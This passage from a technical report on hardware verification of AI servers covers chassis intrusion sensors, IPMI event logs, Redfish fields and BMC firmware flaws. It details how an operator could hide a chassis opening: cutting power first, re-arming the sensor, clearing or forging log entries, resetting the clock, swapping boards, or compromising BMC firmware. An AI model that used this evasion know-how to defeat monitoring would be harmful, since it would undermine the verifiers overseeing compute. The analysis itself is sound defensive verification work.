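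Disabling the switch is difficult for a thief, because it is on the inside of the lid that the thief needs to lift. It is easier for the operator, whose staff install and repair the servers and can reach the switch during any declared repair. One logged and fully explained opening could be enough to hide all the later ones, so an inspector who tested the switch in January would have to test it again after a repair in March.

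An intruder can also get in through a part of the case that the switch doesn't monitor. A switch under the main cover gives no signal when someone opens the drive bay, for example, and Dell has a separate reading for each. Technicians can replace the drives and power supplies of many servers from the front or back with the lid in place. Someone willing to damage the case could cut through a panel, although this leaves marks that a visual inspection should find.

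An intruder who disconnects the power first does not need to reach the switch before opening the lid. If the server senses the lid only while it has power, disconnecting the cords is enough to avoid detection. If it has a battery-backed latch, the intruder must also remove the battery or reset the latch afterwards. An administrator can normally reset the latch through software. Of the mechanisms described here, only the token is meant to reveal that someone removed the battery from an unplugged server, and it exists as a tutorial design.

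False alarms also have ordinary causes. Oracle warns that the X2-4's switch also trips if it is misaligned or if the cover is not properly seated. With normally closed wiring, a broken wire or corroded connector triggers an alarm too. *Intrusion Detection Guide* includes troubleshooting steps for two other problems. A sensor may report an intrusion while the lid is visibly closed, which can happen if the software is configured with the two voltages reversed. A latch may also fail to reset and so report tampering at every start.

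A loose switch is also hard to investigate without causing another event, because the technician has to open the server to reach it. The operator can use the loose switch as the kind of malfunction excuse that Cankaya warns about.

It is unclear how often these sensors raise false alarms or miss openings. Oracle and Dell explain what triggers their sensors but give no rate for either error, and the tutorial can't supply one because its signals are simulated. To calculate the chance of catching an operator, as in the example of the sensor that notices one opening in ten, a verifier would have to measure the rate of missed openings on the server models in question. The verifier could do this fairly cheaply by opening a sample of servers under supervision, some with the power cords connected and some without, and counting how many openings reach the log.

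## Which AI servers have an intrusion sensor, and what else would show an opening?

A verifier has to find out whether a server has an intrusion switch before measuring how often the switch misses an opening. This information is partly public for some recent AI servers, because their BMCs run Linux and the engineers who build them send descriptions of the hardware to the Linux project for review.

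### What the hardware descriptions list

Such a description, called a device tree, lists for Linux the chips and wires that the BMC can reach. Most wires that matter have short names, such as "FAN0_PRESENT_L" for the wire that goes to low voltage when fan 0 is in place. Engineers submit these files by email as patches, or proposed changes, so the titles cited here are email subject lines.

Lai (2024), in *[PATCH v3 2/2] ARM*, described the BMC in Meta's Catalina compute tray, a flat server that slides into a rack. The signal names cover battery detection, loss of chassis power, and the presence of cables, drives, a security chip and a plugged-in debugging device, but none refers to intrusion.

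Wang (2025), in *[PATCH v2 2/2] ARM*, did the same for Clemente, a later Meta tray. That file has four signals for coolant leaks in the chassis and a presence signal for each of eight fans, but again none for intrusion. Wang's version dates from June 2025, and the engineers were still revising the description in August, in *[PATCH v11 0/3] ARM* (2025). According to its changelog, they changed the leak sensor right after Wang's version to match the current design.

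NVIDIA has published descriptions of its own trays. Thai (2025), in *[PATCH v4 3/3] ARM*, covers GB200 NVL, used in NVL72 racks, and Jacky Huang (2026), in *[PATCH v2 2/2] ARM*, covers its successor, Vera Rubin NVL. Many of the names in Meta's two files match NVIDIA's, so Catalina and Clemente evidently use NVIDIA hardware. A third Meta server, Anacapa, seems to belong to AMD's Helios rack design, which its engineers mention by name. Colin Huang (2026), in *[PATCH v2] ARM*, revised Anacapa's signal list in February.

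| Tray | Version | Signal named for intrusion | Other signals that bear on an opening | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Catalina | July 2024 | None | Battery, chassis power loss, presence of cables and parts | Lai |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL | March 2025 | None in the main signal list | Twelve fans, cables, input/output boards, leak alert, location number | Thai |
| Meta Clemente | June 2025 | None | Battery, chassis power loss, fans, power cables, leaks, leak-sensor cables | Wang |
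| Meta Anacapa | February 2026 | None among the revised signals | Leaks by location, presence of modules and network cards | Colin Huang |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL | July 2026 (proposed) | None | Leak alerts, leak test, presence of fans and a drive | Jacky Huang |

### Why a missing name does not settle the question

All five trays use the AST2600, the BMC chip with its own intrusion status bit. A manufacturer could wire a lid switch to the chip's dedicated input instead of to one of the general-purpose wires that the files name. Ly notes that the driver that reads this bit comes from ASPEED's software kit. A manufacturer could therefore also use the driver in its private version of Linux and leave it out of the public file.

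Public files leave some things out. In the Anacapa file's change history, Shen (2025), in *[PATCH v6 0/2] ARM*, lists the removal of "un-documented/unused" entries, including one for a Helios logic chip. Thai removed a setting from NVIDIA's file because it existed only in a private version of Linux. Neither change is evidence of what is on the board.

Signal names are also sometimes added after a file is first published. Lai's Catalina file of July 2024 has no signal for coolant leaks, so a reader at the time might have concluded that the tray had no leak sensors. That November, Lai (2024), in *[PATCH 1/2] ARM*, added four names for signals that show whether leak-sensor cables are present. Colin Huang's update to Anacapa named several previously unnamed wires and changed the meaning of others, including one that went from a power control to a presence signal for a network card.

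Colin Huang took the new signal names from a spreadsheet. Andrew Jeffery, who was reviewing the patch, asked where he could get the spreadsheet and said he suspected he couldn't. Huang agreed to stop citing it. If a Linux reviewer can't see the full list of signals, a verifier would probably have to get it from the manufacturer as a condition of the agreement, preferably with the circuit diagrams.

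The pattern is still weak evidence that these trays have no lid switch. The engineers who wrote the files gave separate names to a dozen fans and to the cables of individual leak sensors, so it would be a little odd if they had fitted an intrusion switch on every platform and never named it. A verifier should treat the sensor as absent until someone shows that it is there.

### Servers with eight accelerators in one case

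Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro also sell servers that hold eight accelerators in a single case. These are more like the machines described in the previous section, with one large cover and a case that slides forward on rails, so a lid switch would detect access to more of the important components.

NVIDIA's product names can confuse a search for intrusion sensors. HGX is a board of accelerators that NVIDIA supplies to server makers. Any lid switch would be part of the case around the board, so two servers with the same HGX board could differ in whether they have one. DGX is a complete server that NVIDIA sells under its own name, so the relevant case is NVIDIA's.

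A verifier would have to check the exact model and the options the buyer ordered, because some Dell models lack an intrusion switch and Lenovo sells one separately for some of its models. A quick first check is whether the Redfish description of the chassis includes an intrusion sensor, as it should if the maker provided for one. Only a test opening can confirm that the sensor works.

### What counts as opening a rack

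In an NVL72 rack, the 72 accelerators sit in 18 compute trays, and other trays hold the switches that connect the accelerators. The trays are stacked closely, so a technician normally has to pull one out before lifting its cover. Pulling it out disconnects it from the coolant couplings and from the copper bar that supplies power at the back of the rack.

The BMC therefore loses power before the cover comes off. A switch that works only on the server's power would miss nearly every opening, including legitimate ones. To record these openings, the switch would need a latch with its own battery, and the public files don't show whether the AST2600's intrusion bit has one on these trays.

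A lid switch also covers little of the rack. An operator could replace a whole tray without lifting a cover. The cables behind the trays, the coolant pipes and the power supplies are all outside the compute trays. For many of the violations a verifier worries about, such as moving accelerators to an undeclared site, it would be more useful to know whether a tray has left its slot.

### Other signs of an opening

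BMCs already collect several signals that could help show that a chassis was opened. The table lists what each would show if someone removed and reinserted a tray, or replaced a board or an accelerator inside it. The last column covers identification memory, the small chips that store boards' serial numbers.

| Signal | Someone pulls the tray and returns it | Someone swaps a board or accelerator | Can a person set it by writing identification memory? |
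|---|---|---|---|
| Power | BMC disappears from the network, then restarts | Same, if the work requires removing the tray | No |
| Presence of parts and cables | No change, if everything is back before the restart | No change, if the replacement fits the same connector | No |
| Location number | Changes if the tray returns to a different slot | No change | No |
| Leak sensors | Alert only if coolant reaches a sensor that has power | Same | No |
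| Board serial number | No change | Changes, unless someone copies the old number | Yes |
| Accelerator serial number | No change | Changes, if the number comes from the accelerator itself | Only if the system takes the number from a board's memory |
| Links to other trays | Drop until the tray is back | Drop during the work | No |

Loss of power is the most dependable of these, because an operator can hardly avoid it. It is also more informative than an interruption in the host's work, because most of the interruptions Meta counted while training Llama 3 need not have taken a BMC offline. A verifier who looked only at trays whose BMCs had gone offline would have fewer events to investigate. Catalina and Clemente both have a signal for loss of chassis power, although the BMC may not have time to record it before shutting down. The monitoring system can still record from outside that the BMC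 stopped responding. It can't distinguish a removed tray from a tripped breaker, except that a breaker would usually cut power to several trays at once.

Presence signals work much like the intrusion switch. While the tray has power, the BMC can register at once that a technician has pulled a fan or a drive from the front, and Catalina's signals for a debugging device could reveal a connection that doesn't require opening the tray. The signals stop when the tray loses power, and the technician may have put everything back by the time the BMC restarts.

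Presence signals show only that something is in the connector. Anacapa has them for four modules that its engineers call EAMs, which are probably the accelerator modules. The BMC would detect an empty connector if an operator removed one of these modules, but the signal would look normal if the operator plugged in a dead module in its place. The NVIDIA-based files have no presence signal that is recognizably for a single accelerator.

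GB200 NVL has six inputs for what Thai's file calls a node location ID, which can distinguish 64 positions. This signal is less common but may be more useful here. If the rack's wiring sets the ID, as the name suggests, the BMC could report that a tray had moved to another slot. It would not detect a different tray placed in the same slot, so a verifier would have to compare the location with the tray's serial numbers.

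#### Leaks as evidence and as an excuse

Liquid cooling gives the BMC sensors that older servers don't have, such as leak sensors, but a log with no leak alerts is poor evidence that a tray stayed in place. A technician who disconnects a coolant coupling might spill a few drops, but well-made couplings close as they separate, and a leak sensor inside the tray can't report anything while the tray has no power.

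A leak alert is more likely to matter as an explanation for an opening. If a tray reports a leak and then goes offline for two hours, the operator has a good reason for having opened it. But the BMC may be able to produce the alert without a leak. Clemente has signals named for injecting small and large leak errors, and Vera Rubin has a leak-test output on each of two boards. Engineers need these functions to check that the alarm works, but an operator might also use them to create a pretext for opening the tray. A verifier should therefore ask to see the wet part or the repair record.

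A disconnected leak sensor could look the same as a dry one, so Catalina and Clemente have separate signals that show whether the sensor cables are plugged in. Anacapa has a signal called "No_Leak_Sensor_flag", apparently to mark a machine without the sensors. Intrusion switches still have this problem. A comparable signal for the lid switch would let a verifier distinguish a closed server from one whose switch is missing.

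#### Serial numbers that someone can rewrite

Comparing serial numbers with an earlier inventory offers the best chance of detecting a swapped part after the power returns. Lai's Catalina file lists 14 memories for field-replaceable units (FRUs), which are parts a technician can replace on site. These units include the power distribution board, the network cards and the two main modules. If a technician replaces one of these boards, the BMC should find a different serial number in the new board's memory.

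These memories are ordinary rewritable chips, some as small as 256 bytes. They store whatever number someone last wrote to them, without a signature to show that it came from the manufacturer. An operator could copy the old board's number to the new board, and the inventory would look unchanged. Operators can also have an honest reason to do this, such as keeping a server's asset number after a repair.

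Write protection on the FRU memory doesn't help much against the operator. Most of the trays have a write-protection signal for it, "BMC_FRU_WP", which NVIDIA's files mark as an output of the BMC, so whoever controls the BMC can presumably turn the protection off. A person with the board on a workbench can also write to the memory chip directly.

The numbers also identify boards, whereas the verifier mainly cares about accelerators. None of the memories in the Catalina and Clemente files has a label for an individual accelerator. If someone replaced an accelerator but kept its board, every number in those memories would stay the same. The verifier would need a number from the accelerator itself, and to know which components passed it along. On Vera Rubin, for example, some identification data seems to reach the BMC through another controller, the HMC, which Jacky Huang's file describes as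 a "virtual EEPROM / sensor proxy". A number the accelerator signed with its own key would be harder to fake on the way.

#### Records outside the tray

Pulling a compute tray from an NVL72 rack also cuts the links between its four accelerators and the other 68. The other 68 and the switch trays still have power, so they can detect the loss, as can the network switch connected to the tray's BMC. On Anacapa, the names of some leak and power signals include "RMC", which probably refers to a management controller for the whole rack. That controller would be another machine that could detect events independently.

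The operator owns all of these machines, but to hide the removal of one tray, it would have to find and alter matching records in several of them. By contrast, an administrator can reset a lid switch with one request to one BMC. A verifier who receives copies of the link and power records as they are written could also look for a tray that lost its links and power at the same moment, then ask to see the repair booking.

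## How is an opening recorded, and who can erase the record?

An administrator can reset the intrusion sensor, so a verifier checking for past openings depends mostly on the system event log (SEL). Each entry is only 16 bytes long, and a login below administrator level is enough to erase it.

### The 16 bytes of an entry

The layout comes from the IPMI 2.0 specification, which Intel (2015) and its partners revised in April of that year. Here is an invented entry for a server whose lid someone has just lifted, written in hexadecimal (base 16):

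`01 00 02 29 76 68 4C 20 00 04 05 23 6F 00 FF FF`

| Bytes | Value | Field | Meaning here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 01 00 | Record ID | Entry number 1 |
| 3 | 02 | Record type | Standard system event |
| 4–7 | 29 76 68 4C | Timestamp | 15 August 2010, 23:20:09 |
| 8–9 | 20 00 | Source | The BMC itself |
| 10 | 04 | Format version | Current format (IPMI 1.0 used 03) |
| 11 | 05 | Sensor type | Physical security |
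| 12 | 23 | Sensor number | The maker's number for this switch |
| 13 | 6F | Direction and event type | The condition has begun |
| 14 | 00 | Event data 1 | Offset 00h, general chassis intrusion |
| 15–16 | FF FF | Event data 2 and 3 | Unspecified |

The time bytes are from an example in Intel's *Basic Decoding of a SEL Record*, part of a troubleshooting guide for its server boards. The BMC stores the lowest byte first, so reversing the four bytes gives the hexadecimal number 4C687629. In decimal, this is 1,281,914,409, the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Intel's example gives the result in universal time, but under IPMI a reader should treat the log's clock as local time unless someone has told the BMC its time zone. A verifier who doesn't know this could be several hours off when comparing entries with repair bookings.

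The first bit of byte 13 shows whether the condition has begun or ended. If the BMC also logs the closing of the lid, that second entry has EF in place of 6F. Suppose its timestamp is 7D 7C 68 4C. The lid was then off for

4C687C7Dh − 4C687629h = 654h = 1,620 seconds, or 27 minutes.

That would be long enough for the TEE.fail attack, even if the attack takes 15 minutes, the longer estimate. Without a closing entry, the verifier knows only when the opening began.

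The IPMI log format has no field for who opened the case or why. Entries aren't signed, and no checksum links each one to the entry before it. A gap in the record IDs doesn't prove that an entry was deleted, because IPMI doesn't require the numbers to be consecutive. A reader who finds entries 16 and 18 can't tell whether entry 17 ever existed.

### Which part of the case

The last digit of byte 14 is the offset, which identifies the kind of physical security event. General chassis intrusion is 00h. IPMI also has offsets for the drive bay (01h), input/output card area (02h), processor area (03h) and fan area (06h). Offset 05h is for unauthorized docking, which hardly applies to a rack server.

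These offsets could help a verifier decide which openings to investigate, since someone who opens the drive bay may not be able to reach the accelerators. But the maker can only use the offsets if it fits separate switches. A server with a single switch under its main cover would probably report every opening as 00h. There is no offset for accelerators, although a maker might use 02h for accelerators that plug in as ordinary cards.

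The remaining offset, 04h, is named "LAN leash lost". According to the page on chassis events in the same troubleshooting guide, Intel's boards log it when someone unplugs a network cable that was connected when the BMC started. Moving a server to another site requires unplugging that cable, so this entry could reveal a removal even if nobody lifts the lid. But an operator can avoid the entry by disconnecting the power first, and a faulty cable or network switch can also cause it.

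Intel's guide also warns that offset 00h can mean either that somebody opened the chassis or that the sensor isn't connected. It tells the reader to check the switch's cable first, then whether the switch makes proper contact with the lid closed, and only then to conclude that someone has opened the server.

The log entry for an opening may not look urgent. NetApp's *General Chassis Intrusion alert reported on StorageGRID appliance BMC*, a support article, describes a storage machine whose BMC logs the intrusion as "Information", while its storage software treats the same event as a warning. A monitoring system that discards informational entries would drop the intrusion record the verifier wants.

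### Other entries near an opening

Other SEL entries could help a verifier interpret an intrusion event, if the maker has chosen to generate them. Standard events cover loss of input power and an open latch on a replaceable part. Another event type records hardware changes, and an extra byte can show whether someone replaced a board with an equivalent one or with a newer or older one. An intrusion entry followed by a hardware change that matches the repair booking would be consistent with an honest repair. If the booking mentions only a fan but the log shows a new board, the verifier could ask why the board was replaced.

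The BMC can also log when someone starts or ends a session on it, along with the user account number and channel. A session that started a few minutes before the sensor returned to normal would suggest who reset it. These entries are in the same SEL as the intrusion event, so anyone who clears the log erases both.

### What Redfish adds

In Redfish, DMTF gives the chassis an object called PhysicalSecurity, which has one field for the state of the intrusion sensor and another for the way it re-arms. The state has three possible values:

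- "Normal" means that the server detects no physical security problem "at this time".
- "HardwareIntrusion" means that a door, lock or other protection is in an insecure state, which covers an open lid.
- "TamperingDetected" means that the server has detected physical tampering with the monitored equipment. A simple lid switch can't distinguish tampering from an ordinary opening, so a server with nothing else would probably never report this value.

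The Redfish object contains no time and no count of openings. A reading of "Normal" could mean that the lid has been on for a year or that an administrator reset the sensor a minute ago. To find out which, a program has to check the logs, which the chassis description links to separately. Because a maker may combine several physical sensors into this one state, Redfish may not show which part of the case is open even when the offset in the SEL does.

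DMTF makes both the sensor's state and its re-arm setting writable. An administrator's software may be able to reset the state directly or change the re-arm setting from manual to automatic. With the automatic setting, the BMC should restore "Normal" once it no longer detects an open lid, so the warning would disappear without a direct reset. A maker may not support both changes, so a verifier would have to test them on the model in question.

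Redfish handles rack doors differently. The state of a door (open, closed, locked, or open with the lock engaged) is read-only, while a separate field lets an administrator lock or unlock it. Software can therefore unlock a rack door through Redfish but can't mark an open door as closed. A similar read-only field for the lid's position would be useful, because an administrator could then reset the warning without hiding that the lid was still off.

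### Automatic and manual re-arming compared

In the change that added re-arm modes to OpenBMC, Ly reports a five-step test of manual mode on Ampere's Mt. Mitchell server platform. The table compares its results with what automatic mode would show at each step. For automatic mode, Ly reports only that the state is "Normal" with the cover closed and "HardwareIntrusion" with it open, so the last column is inferred from those two results.

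| Step | Manual mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone opens the cover | HardwareIntrusion | HardwareIntrusion |
| 2. Someone closes it | HardwareIntrusion | Normal |
| 3. Someone opens it again | HardwareIntrusion | HardwareIntrusion |
| 4. An administrator re-arms the sensor | Normal | HardwareIntrusion |
| 5. Someone closes the cover | Normal | Normal |

Automatic mode is the default. On a server that uses it, the sensor state no longer shows the first opening by step 2, and only the log still records it. A verifier who relied on the state alone would have to request it while the lid was off. If a monitoring system requests the state once an hour, at times unrelated to the opening, the chance of catching a ten-minute opening is 10/60, or about 17%. For an opening of three minutes, Schneier's figure for TEE.fail, the chance is 5%. An operator who knows when the requests arrive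 can reduce it to zero.

Manual mode is better because the warning remains after the cover is closed. But at step 4 the state becomes "Normal" while the cover is still open, which doesn't fit DMTF's definition of "Normal". An administrator could re-arm the sensor a minute after a technician opens the server, and anyone who checked the state during the rest of the work would see nothing wrong. The log should still contain the original opening, but anyone relying on the state would misjudge how long the server was open.

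Other makers handle the reset differently. The switch in Netgate's 8300 network appliance registers an opening even if the power was off at the time. Netgate's *Re-arm the Chassis Intrusion Switch* tells the owner to replace and fasten the cover completely before re-arming the sensor, and to check the reading afterwards. It doesn't say what happens if someone re-arms the sensor with the cover off.

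The 8300 also runs its fans at a higher fixed speed until someone re-arms the sensor. The extra noise and electricity use give the owner's staff a reason to re-arm it soon. The higher fan speed may also leave a second trace of the opening. If the owner's monitoring system keeps a history of fan speeds, it would include unusually fast, steady readings that end when the sensor is re-armed, and clearing the SEL would not remove them.

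### What an ordinary login can change

An operator can alter this evidence without breaking into its own BMC. IPMI sorts accounts by privilege, and the three levels that matter here are User, Operator and Administrator. Operator, the middle level, is for staff who need to restart machines and change sensor settings but not manage other people's accounts. The name does not refer to the operator that owns or runs the servers.

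The table lists what someone can do to the intrusion record with the commands in the IPMI specification, and the lowest privilege level each command requires.

| Action | Lowest level | Effect | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arm the sensor | Operator | Can remove the current warning | The SEL entry stays |
| Clear the log | Operator | Erases every entry | Time of the last erasure, perhaps a "log cleared" entry |
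| Delete one entry (optional command) | Operator | Removes that entry and leaves the rest | Time of the last erasure |
| Turn off the sensor's events | Operator | Later openings produce no entry | The current setting, perhaps a "logging disabled" entry |
| Overwrite the sensor's reading, if the maker allows it | Operator | An open lid can read as closed | No standard event |
| Set the clock | Operator | Later entries have the wrong time | Time zone becomes "unspecified", perhaps a pair of clock entries |
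| Add an entry | Operator | The log contains an invented event | The entry itself, which may look genuine |
| Let the log fill up | None | The BMC may drop later events | Overflow flag, perhaps a "log full" entry |
| Turn off all event logging | Access from the host | No new entries of any kind | Perhaps an "all logging disabled" entry |
| Change which events cause alerts | Administrator | No alert goes out | The current setting |

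Changing the alert settings requires a higher privilege level than erasing the log. This is reasonable for an owner worried about dishonest technicians. A technician with an Operator-level account can open a server and clear the log, but can't stop the alert sent when the lid came off, and the owner can compare that alert with the log. This separation helps a verifier much less, because the party under suspicion holds accounts at every level.

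The levels also apply mainly to logins over the network. The connection between the host and the BMC has no sessions, and Intel's specification allows any command there unless it states an exception. Someone with full control of the host's operating system may therefore be able to clear the log without a BMC password and without first leaving a session entry in it. This can include a customer who rents a whole server, unless the maker or the data center has blocked the connection.

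Netgate's instructions use this route. The owner can view the sensor's state on the BMC's web page but can re-arm it only with command-line tools, the only supported method, either on the machine itself or over the network. Nutanix requires an administrator login for a reset, while the IPMI standard requires only the Operator level. Before relying on the stricter rule, a verifier should check whether a Nutanix BMC also accepts the standard IPMI command from a lower account or from the host.

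### Clearing the log

IPMI has a safeguard against clearing the log by accident. A program must reserve the log, check that someone has dealt with every entry, and then send the command to clear it. If a new event arrives before that command, the BMC cancels the reservation and won't clear the log, so an administrator can't erase an unread fan failure by mistake. The safeguard doesn't stop someone from deliberately erasing an intrusion event that has already arrived, because they can make a reservation too.

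The BMC records when its log was last erased and returns that time to anyone who requests a summary of the log. It keeps only the latest time, so a routine erasure in March overwrites the time of a suspicious one in February. The time comes from the log's own clock, which the account that erased the log can also set.

The other trace is a standard event named "Log Area Reset/Cleared". A BMC that writes this event into the newly emptied log leaves a sign that earlier entries existed. The specification defines the event, but its description of the clear command doesn't require the BMC to write it. A verifier could check whether a particular BMC does so by clearing a test server's log and reading what remains.

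A "cleared" entry shows that a log was erased but not what it contained. Administrators clear logs for ordinary reasons, such as after a repair or when the log is nearly full. If an agreement let them do this freely, the verifier would often find a cleared log with an innocent explanation. A better agreement would forbid clearing between inspections, or require a full copy first, so that clearing the log without following the rule counts as a violation in itself.

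Deleting a single entry is more useful to a cheater, because the remaining log looks busy and normal. The delete command is optional, and the log summary shows whether a BMC supports it. All else being equal, a verifier should prefer servers whose BMCs don't.

On Supermicro's servers, resetting the intrusion sensor may also erase the log entry. When a customer asked how to fix a "General Chassis Intrusion" event in the SEL, Supermicro (2024) said to reset the sensor on the BMC's web page, which "will clear the alert and SEL event." Taken literally, this means the reset erases the entry, but it could mean only that the event stops appearing as a current problem. An older answer (Supermicro, 2018) mentions only the alert, which in that customer's case had stayed on after a reboot with the lid in place. A verifier could find out which reading is correct in a few minutes by opening a server,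 resetting the sensor and reading the log.

### Stopping entries before they appear

Erasing an entry usually changes the recorded time of the last erasure, so a cheater leaves less evidence by preventing the BMC from writing the entry at all. On some ASRock Rack boards, for example, an administrator can turn intrusion logging off before opening the server and turn it on again afterwards.

The company's instructions explain how to read the setting, so a verifier can check whether logging is on today. But they don't mention any record of earlier values, and if logging was turned off only during the opening, checks before and after would both find it on. Frequent checks at unpredictable moments would help somewhat, but like frequent requests for the sensor state, they could miss a short opening.

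IPMI has a general command for turning off a sensor's events. It also has standard log entries that can record disabled logging, including one for a particular type of event and another for all events. If a BMC writes such an entry whenever someone turns logging off, the cheater has to erase that entry too, which changes the recorded time of the last erasure. This is worth testing on any model that a verifier plans to rely on.

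A maker can also allow software to overwrite a sensor's reading. The BMC's description of each sensor has a bit to show whether this is possible, but makers may leave the bit unset even when it is, so a verifier can't rule out overwriting by reading the description.

### Changing the time

Suppose an operator has a repair scheduled for Tuesday and opens the server again, without permission, on Friday. If someone sets the BMC's clock back to Tuesday before the second opening, the log will show both openings on Tuesday. A reader might assume that the technician reopened the server to finish the repair.

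Such a change can leave several signs. One is the order of entries in the SEL, which keeps them as they arrived. Any entry from Wednesday or Thursday would come before one dated Tuesday, and a simple program could find times that run backwards. Innocent causes can produce the same pattern. A log kept in local time may go back an hour every autumn, and administrators correct clocks that have drifted. If the server logged nothing on those days, the order of entries won't reveal the change.

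IPMI provides a pair of log entries for clock changes, one just before and one just after, so that a reader can work out the true interval between events. The software that changes the clock is normally responsible for writing these entries, so an operator who didn't want an accurate log could use a program that leaves them out.

Setting the clock automatically leaves one small trace, because it resets the stored time zone to "unspecified" until software writes it again. A verifier who recorded a time zone in January and found none in March could infer that someone had probably set the clock in between.

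### Invented entries and full logs

The command for adding an entry exists so that the host's start-up firmware can report problems it finds. For standard entries, the BMC replaces the record ID and the timestamp with its own values. The sender supplies everything else, including the source and the sensor type, and the specification's description of the command mentions no check on these values. An invented entry can therefore look like one that the BMC wrote about its own sensor.

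An operator could log false intrusion events for a few weeks to support a claim that the switch is loose, then dismiss a real opening as another fault. It could also log a false power failure to explain why a server went offline.

The verifier is better off with a read-only account. If its account can add entries, an operator who is caught can claim that the verifier planted the evidence, and nothing in the 16-byte entry would disprove this.

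A full log can leave no record of an opening even if no one erases anything. The specification gives an example of a log with room for 215 entries, which a server producing five events a day would fill in 43 days. The BMC may then drop new events, and an overflow flag in the log summary shows when this has happened. Some BMCs overwrite the oldest entries instead, so later events eventually replace the record of an opening.

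The standard also provides warnings when the log is 75% and 100% full. In the example, the BMC would generate the first warning on the 162nd entry. The owner should then copy the log and clear it, but an operator can ignore the warning and blame neglect. The BMC can still send alerts when the log is full, so the monitoring system might receive notice of an opening that the SEL didn't record.

AI servers may have this problem more often than other servers, because their frequent hardware faults can produce log entries. A verifier should ask how many entries the log holds and what happens to new entries once it is full.

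### Logs outside the SEL

Some makers' servers also keep logs separate from the SEL. Dell has a Lifecycle Log, and HPE has separate management and security logs. IPMI's clear command applies only to the SEL, so using it should leave these other logs intact. An intrusion event recorded in both the SEL and another log is harder to erase completely.

How much harder it is to erase a maker's own log depends on that maker's firmware. IPMI doesn't govern who, if anyone, may clear such a log, or whether clearing it leaves an entry with a name and a time. It does define a standard event that reports when someone clears, disables or re-enables the maker's log, but that event goes into the SEL, which the same person can clear next. A verifier should first check whether the maker's log includes intrusion events, because a permanent log of firmware updates wouldn't show that someone had opened the chassis.

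Software on the host may keep another copy. In NetApp's example, the storage software logged its chassis warning in its own file, timestamped to a fraction of a second. Clearing the BMC's log would leave that file untouched. The operator also controls the host and could edit the file, but would have to know it existed. Copies on machines that the operator doesn't control would be much stronger evidence.

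### Factory resets and replaced boards

Restarting the BMC should not erase the SEL, because IPMI requires the log to be in storage that keeps its contents without power. A factory reset might erase it. IPMI has two commands to restart a BMC but none to restore its factory settings, so each maker decides whether a factory reset removes only passwords and network addresses or the logs too. A firmware update can also affect the evidence, since the specification allows for the BMC losing the stored time of the last entry when a component is updated.

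For each model, a verifier would want to open the lid, perform the reset, and check which log entries remain. This test should cover the SEL and any separate log the maker provides, because a reset may affect them differently. It should also cover the most thorough reset option the maker offers, such as a function for wiping a server before its owner sells it.

Replacing the main board gets around all of these protections. If the BMC and its storage are on that board, the log is removed with it, and the new board arrives with an empty log or with entries from another machine. Boards do fail, so an operator can have a legitimate reason to replace one. But an operator could also keep a spare board with a clean history and install it after a forbidden modification.

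A changed serial number could reveal the swap, but the IPMI command for rewriting that number needs only the Operator privilege level, as does the command for clearing the log. It would be more reliable to require the operator to keep every replaced board until an inspector had read its log, with a missing board counting against the operator. The burden would be small, although an inspector may need a working chassis to power the board up, and a board that has really failed may never start again.

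### What a read-only account can check

A User-level account, the lowest of the three levels, gives access to most of the traces in the IPMI standard. A verifier with one can read every SEL entry, the number of entries, the times of the latest addition and erasure, the overflow flag, the clock's current time, and whether the intrusion sensor's events are turned on. The account can't clear or add anything, which protects the verifier from being accused of planting evidence.

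A verifier can detect an erasure by comparing one reading with the next. Suppose the summary in January shows 40 entries and a last erasure on 3 January, and in March it shows 12 entries and a last erasure on 20 February. The verifier knows that someone cleared the log between the two readings, and can ask for the repair records from around 20 February. If the last erasure is still 3 January and the first 40 entries are unchanged, probably no one has used the ordinary commands to clear the log or delete entries.

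This comparison wouldn't detect an opening that happened while logging was off or the server's power was disconnected. It also assumes that the BMC returns accurate data, and an operator who could replace the BMC's firmware could make it return whatever the verifier expected.

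## What is the record worth if the management controller is compromised?

The BMC reads the intrusion switch, keeps the clock that dates each event, stores the log and answers the verifier's requests, so anyone who controls its firmware controls all four functions.

Suppose a technician opens a server at 02:10 and closes it at 02:35. Altered firmware could ignore the change in voltage and log nothing. It could date the entry to last Tuesday's repair, or delete it the next morning without changing the recorded time of the last erasure. It could keep a correct log for the operator and send the verifier a different one. The verifier also reads the traces of a cleared log through the BMC, so the firmware could falsify those too, and comparing the January and March readings would reveal nothing suspicious.

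An outsider with a stolen administrator login can clear the log or re-arm the sensor without altering the firmware, just as the owner's staff can, and will leave the same traces. Altering the firmware takes more skill but can also remove those traces. The BMC flaws that researchers have published since 2019 differ in which of these attacks they allow and what access the attacker needs first.

### Flaws that start from the host

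In January 2019, Andrew Jeffery and four other engineers disclosed a flaw, nicknamed Pantsdown, in the AST2400 and AST2500, two older BMC chips from ASPEED. *CVE-2019-6260* (2019), the discoverers' own account, describes how software on the host can read and write all of the BMC's memory through the connections between the two. ASPEED had built several of these connections so that engineers could rescue a BMC with broken firmware during development.

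An attacker needed full control of the host's operating system, but no BMC password, to copy the BMC's firmware or replace it while the BMC was running. The flaw was in the BMC chips and their usual settings, so it affected servers running OpenBMC, AMI's firmware or Supermicro's firmware. Companies that rent out whole servers had particular reason to worry because their customers have full control of the host.

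The fix is to turn the connections off in firmware, and each server model needs its own version. OpenBMC let each model's maintainers decide whether to apply it, because some models used the connections for legitimate purposes. A verifier therefore can't tell from the OpenBMC version number alone whether an older server is safe. OpenCVE's database entry *CVE-2019-6260* (2019) shows that the flaw is not on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The flaw is mostly no longer a concern for recent AI servers, because the five trays whose hardware descriptions are public all use the newer AST2600, although the discoverers had not examined that chip.

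An attacker with access to the BMC's memory could presumably change any part of the log stored there. Replacing the firmware would give the attacker lasting control, but the BMC goes offline during the replacement and restart, and the monitoring system might record the gap.

Chen and Oswald (2023), in *PMFault*, found another way to compromise the BMC from the host, on Supermicro's X11SSL-CF board. The BMC accepted firmware without a valid Supermicro signature, so someone with full control of the host could install a modified version, again without a BMC password. A malicious insider with a BMC login could do the same over the network.

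Chen and Oswald targeted the BMC because it could set the main processor's voltage. By lowering the voltage at the right moment, they caused errors in calculations inside SGX, Intel's protected mode. In 253 tests over about nine hours, they recovered a secret key 66 times. They also permanently destroyed two processors by raising the voltage. None of this required opening the chassis, so an accurate intrusion log could contain no sign of an attack on the server's protected memory. SGX's attestation wouldn't reveal the attack either, because it doesn't cover the BMC or its firmware.

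In tests on an ASRock board, someone in control of the host could also shut off the processor's power, and the server recovered only after somebody cut its power by hand. An operator could cause this fault deliberately to justify sending a technician to unplug the server, and many intrusion switches stop working when the server is unplugged.

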